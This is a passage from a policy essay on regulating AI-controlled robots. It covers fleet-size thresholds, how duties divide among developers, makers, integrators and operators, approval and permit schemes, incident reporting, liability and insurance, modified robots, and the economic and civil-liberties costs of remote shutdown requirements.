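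Fleet size matters because one flaw can affect every robot with the same software. A company could stay under a limit of 1,000 robots by dividing its fleet among subsidiaries. Counting all the robots that accept updates signed with the same key would prevent that, and would also measure how many robots an attacker could reach with one stolen key.

A combination of requirements seems best. Any robot that can move around and handle objects would need basic protections such as a local stop. It would also need outside testing if it can exert at least a given force, works in a care setting, or belongs to a group of more than a given number of robots that share a key.

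### Dividing the duties

A single robot may contain one company's model and another's motors. The Chinese proposal would define separate responsibilities for developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The division of responsibilities below would suit the restrictions discussed here.

| Party | Main duties | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test how the model behaves when it controls a body, and disclose known failures | Which robot somebody connects it to |
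| Robot maker | Provide the safety controller, stop, signed updates and records | What a buyer adds later |
| Integrator, which fits the robot to a particular job | Test the complete system, and list the actions that need approval | Later updates from its suppliers |
| Operator, which runs the robot from day to day | Set boundaries, staff the approvals and report accidents | Hidden faults |
| Owner | Install security updates, and leave the restraints in place | Almost everything, if the maker runs the robot remotely |

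If a robot in a care home poured boiling water on a resident, responsibility would depend on the cause. If the camera software failed to detect the resident's hand, the question would be whether the developer or the robot's maker knew of the weakness. If a visitor gave the order, the home would have to explain why the robot accepted it. If an intruder used a flaw that the maker had already fixed, the home might be at fault for not installing the update.

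The resident should not have to prove all this before receiving money. A law could make one party, probably the maker or the operator, pay the claim first and then recover the others' shares from them. Those companies hold the logs and the contracts, so they are better able to argue about the cause.

The categories also overlap. A company that sells a home robot, supplies its model and employs the people who steer it would have the first four sets of duties, leaving few for the family.

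### Approval, licences and inspection

Approval before sale is the strictest of the usual methods, but the approved robot will change with its next update. Ingold suggests copying a method that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical software, in which the regulator approves certain kinds of change in advance. A maker might get permission to improve the robot's grip on crockery without a new review, but not to raise its top speed.

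Permits let a regulator act after a robot is sold. California can suspend a driverless-car company's permit, and a similar permit for robot fleets could depend on test results and prompt security fixes. Permits would suit hospitals and warehouses better than households, because few officials would want to license every household that has a robot.

Inspectors can't check every robot, so they would do better to inspect makers, large operators and the servers that send updates, and to buy a few robots anonymously. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND recommend new institutions to oversee robots, and cite aviation regulators and air accident investigators as imperfect models. Ingold proposes appointing a lead agency or creating a national robotics safety board.

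### Incident reports, liability and insurance

American law has several models for incident reporting. According to Ingold, employers must report a death at work within eight hours, and a 2022 law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting significant cyber incidents. He proposes that robot companies report near misses and unexpected behaviour as well as injuries. It is unclear which agency would receive these reports. Companies might also report less if each near miss could be used against them in court, so a law could keep near-miss reports out of lawsuits while leaving the robot's own logs available to victims.

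Product liability doesn't depend on inspections, but it applies only after somebody is hurt. An injured American can usually argue that a product had a defective design, was badly made, or lacked a proper warning. A litigator writing on Mondaq expects the design argument to be difficult when a robot keeps learning after the sale, because it is unclear which version counts as the design. The litigator considers failure to warn more promising, for example when buyers don't understand that a remote operator can see into their home.

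Ingold proposes two levels of liability. A company that followed an approved safety framework would pay only if the victim proved it had been careless, while any other company would pay whether or not it was careless. This rewards compliance but makes compensation harder to get when the framework is weak. No mature framework of this kind exists for robots yet.

Insurers could offer a discount for robots with a tested stop. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing an injury that costs $50,000. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, or $50 per robot. But if a hijacker used 1,000 of the robots to injure one person each on the same day, the injuries would cost $50 million, or 100 years of expected claims. Insurers are likely to exclude or cap coverage for such an event, so the state or the victims would bear the largest risk.

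Existing insurance policies have gaps. According to a litigator writing on Mondaq, a home policy might pay for a visitor's injury but probably not for a claim that the robot recorded the visitor unlawfully, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. Many policies don't mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the policyholder knows what they cover.

### Imported, home-built and modified robots

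Customs officers can stop a container of humanoids that lack an approval mark. They will find it harder to check single robots that people order online. If online marketplaces had to verify the mark before listing a robot, they would catch many of these sales.

Rules on sale do not cover home-built robots, because nobody sells them, but a ban on dangerous conduct can, such as H.5444, which would apply to anyone who modifies or possesses an armed robot. A state could also regulate home-built robots according to where people use them, as it does with home-built aircraft. Few hobbyists could build a strong, agile humanoid in 2026, though cheaper parts may change that.

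Modification is the more common problem. An owner might install a stronger gripper or disconnect a sensor that keeps stopping the robot. Whoever makes a change that affects safety could take on the maker's duties for that change, and the original maker would stay responsible for the rest. A tamper-resistant identifier would help investigators establish the robot's condition when it left the factory. The rule should still allow repairs, or makers could use safety law to force owners to buy their parts.

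Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can copy the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A licensing duty on the developer would have little effect on existing copies, and a ban on publication would also stop independent researchers from studying robot models. The law could instead place the duty on whoever connects the model to a body that can hurt people. That would work against companies, but a malicious individual would ignore it, so the robot's hardware limits would matter more.

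### The case against broad restrictions

Restrictions can deprive people of help they need. Suppose a robot would save each of 100,000 family carers an hour a day. Delaying its approval by six months would deprive them of about 18 million hours of help. Regulators have to weigh that loss against the injuries the delay prevents, and a cautious regulator may give the lost hours too little weight because carers don't sue when a robot's approval is delayed.

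Ingold concedes that testing before sale could put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals with fewer rules. Shares in Unitree, which earns 40% of its revenue abroad, fell by 8% after China announced its own licences, according to UA.News, a sign that investors expect the licences to cost companies money. A country can protect its companies at home by applying the same rules to imports, as the EU does with machinery, but they could still lose sales elsewhere.

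Large companies may also gain from strict rules. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, a maker that sells 100,000 robots pays $20 per robot, while one that sells 200 pays $10,000, twice the price of Unitree's cheapest humanoid. The established makers on China's drafting list will also help decide what the tests contain. A regulator could charge fees in proportion to sales and give small, low-powered fleets a simpler test. But exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because their robots can injure people just as badly.

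The civil-liberties objection is that a shutdown mechanism lets companies and governments switch off machines that other people own. A company could use a mechanism meant for dangerous robots to stop one whose owner has missed a payment. 1X offers its home robot NEO for $499 a month, and a person who relied on such a robot to get out of bed would have little bargaining power. A government could use the same mechanism to disable robots belonging to journalists or political opponents. Identifiers and location beacons would make those people easier to find.

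Requiring two signatures on a fleet-wide order helps only if the signers are independent. The law would also need to say when anyone may use the remote-stop channel. It could require a court order except in an immediate emergency, forbid stops over unpaid bills, and give owners a quick appeal and a record of who sent the order. None of this would restrain a government that ignores its own courts. People in such countries have good reason to prefer a robot that only someone standing next to it can stop.

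### RAND's trade-off

Vermeer and colleagues accept that nearly every restriction has an economic cost, so they generally prefer restrictions for particular settings. But they would ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots run by AGI for all civilian uses.

The argument for acting early is that changing a design later costs more. Suppose a separate stop circuit adds $50 to a robot when the maker includes it from the start, and $500 when a technician has to fit it later. For 100,000 robots, the total would be $5 million from the start or $50 million later. Owners who are used to wireless updates will also resist a rule that makes them use a cable.

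If legislators act early, they may fix the wrong design in law. For example, a rule written for factory arms could require humanoids to cut their power immediately, which would make them fall over. This risk partly supports Paul's call for more study, but that call is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a duty to show that the robot stops safely.

Writing for RAND, Vermeer and colleagues say that policymakers will probably not regret acting early if the risks grow along with AI and the number of robots. A stop circuit would be worth $50 even if those risks never grew, because it also prevents ordinary accidents. A production cap or a ban on capable on-board computers would be much harder to justify in that case.
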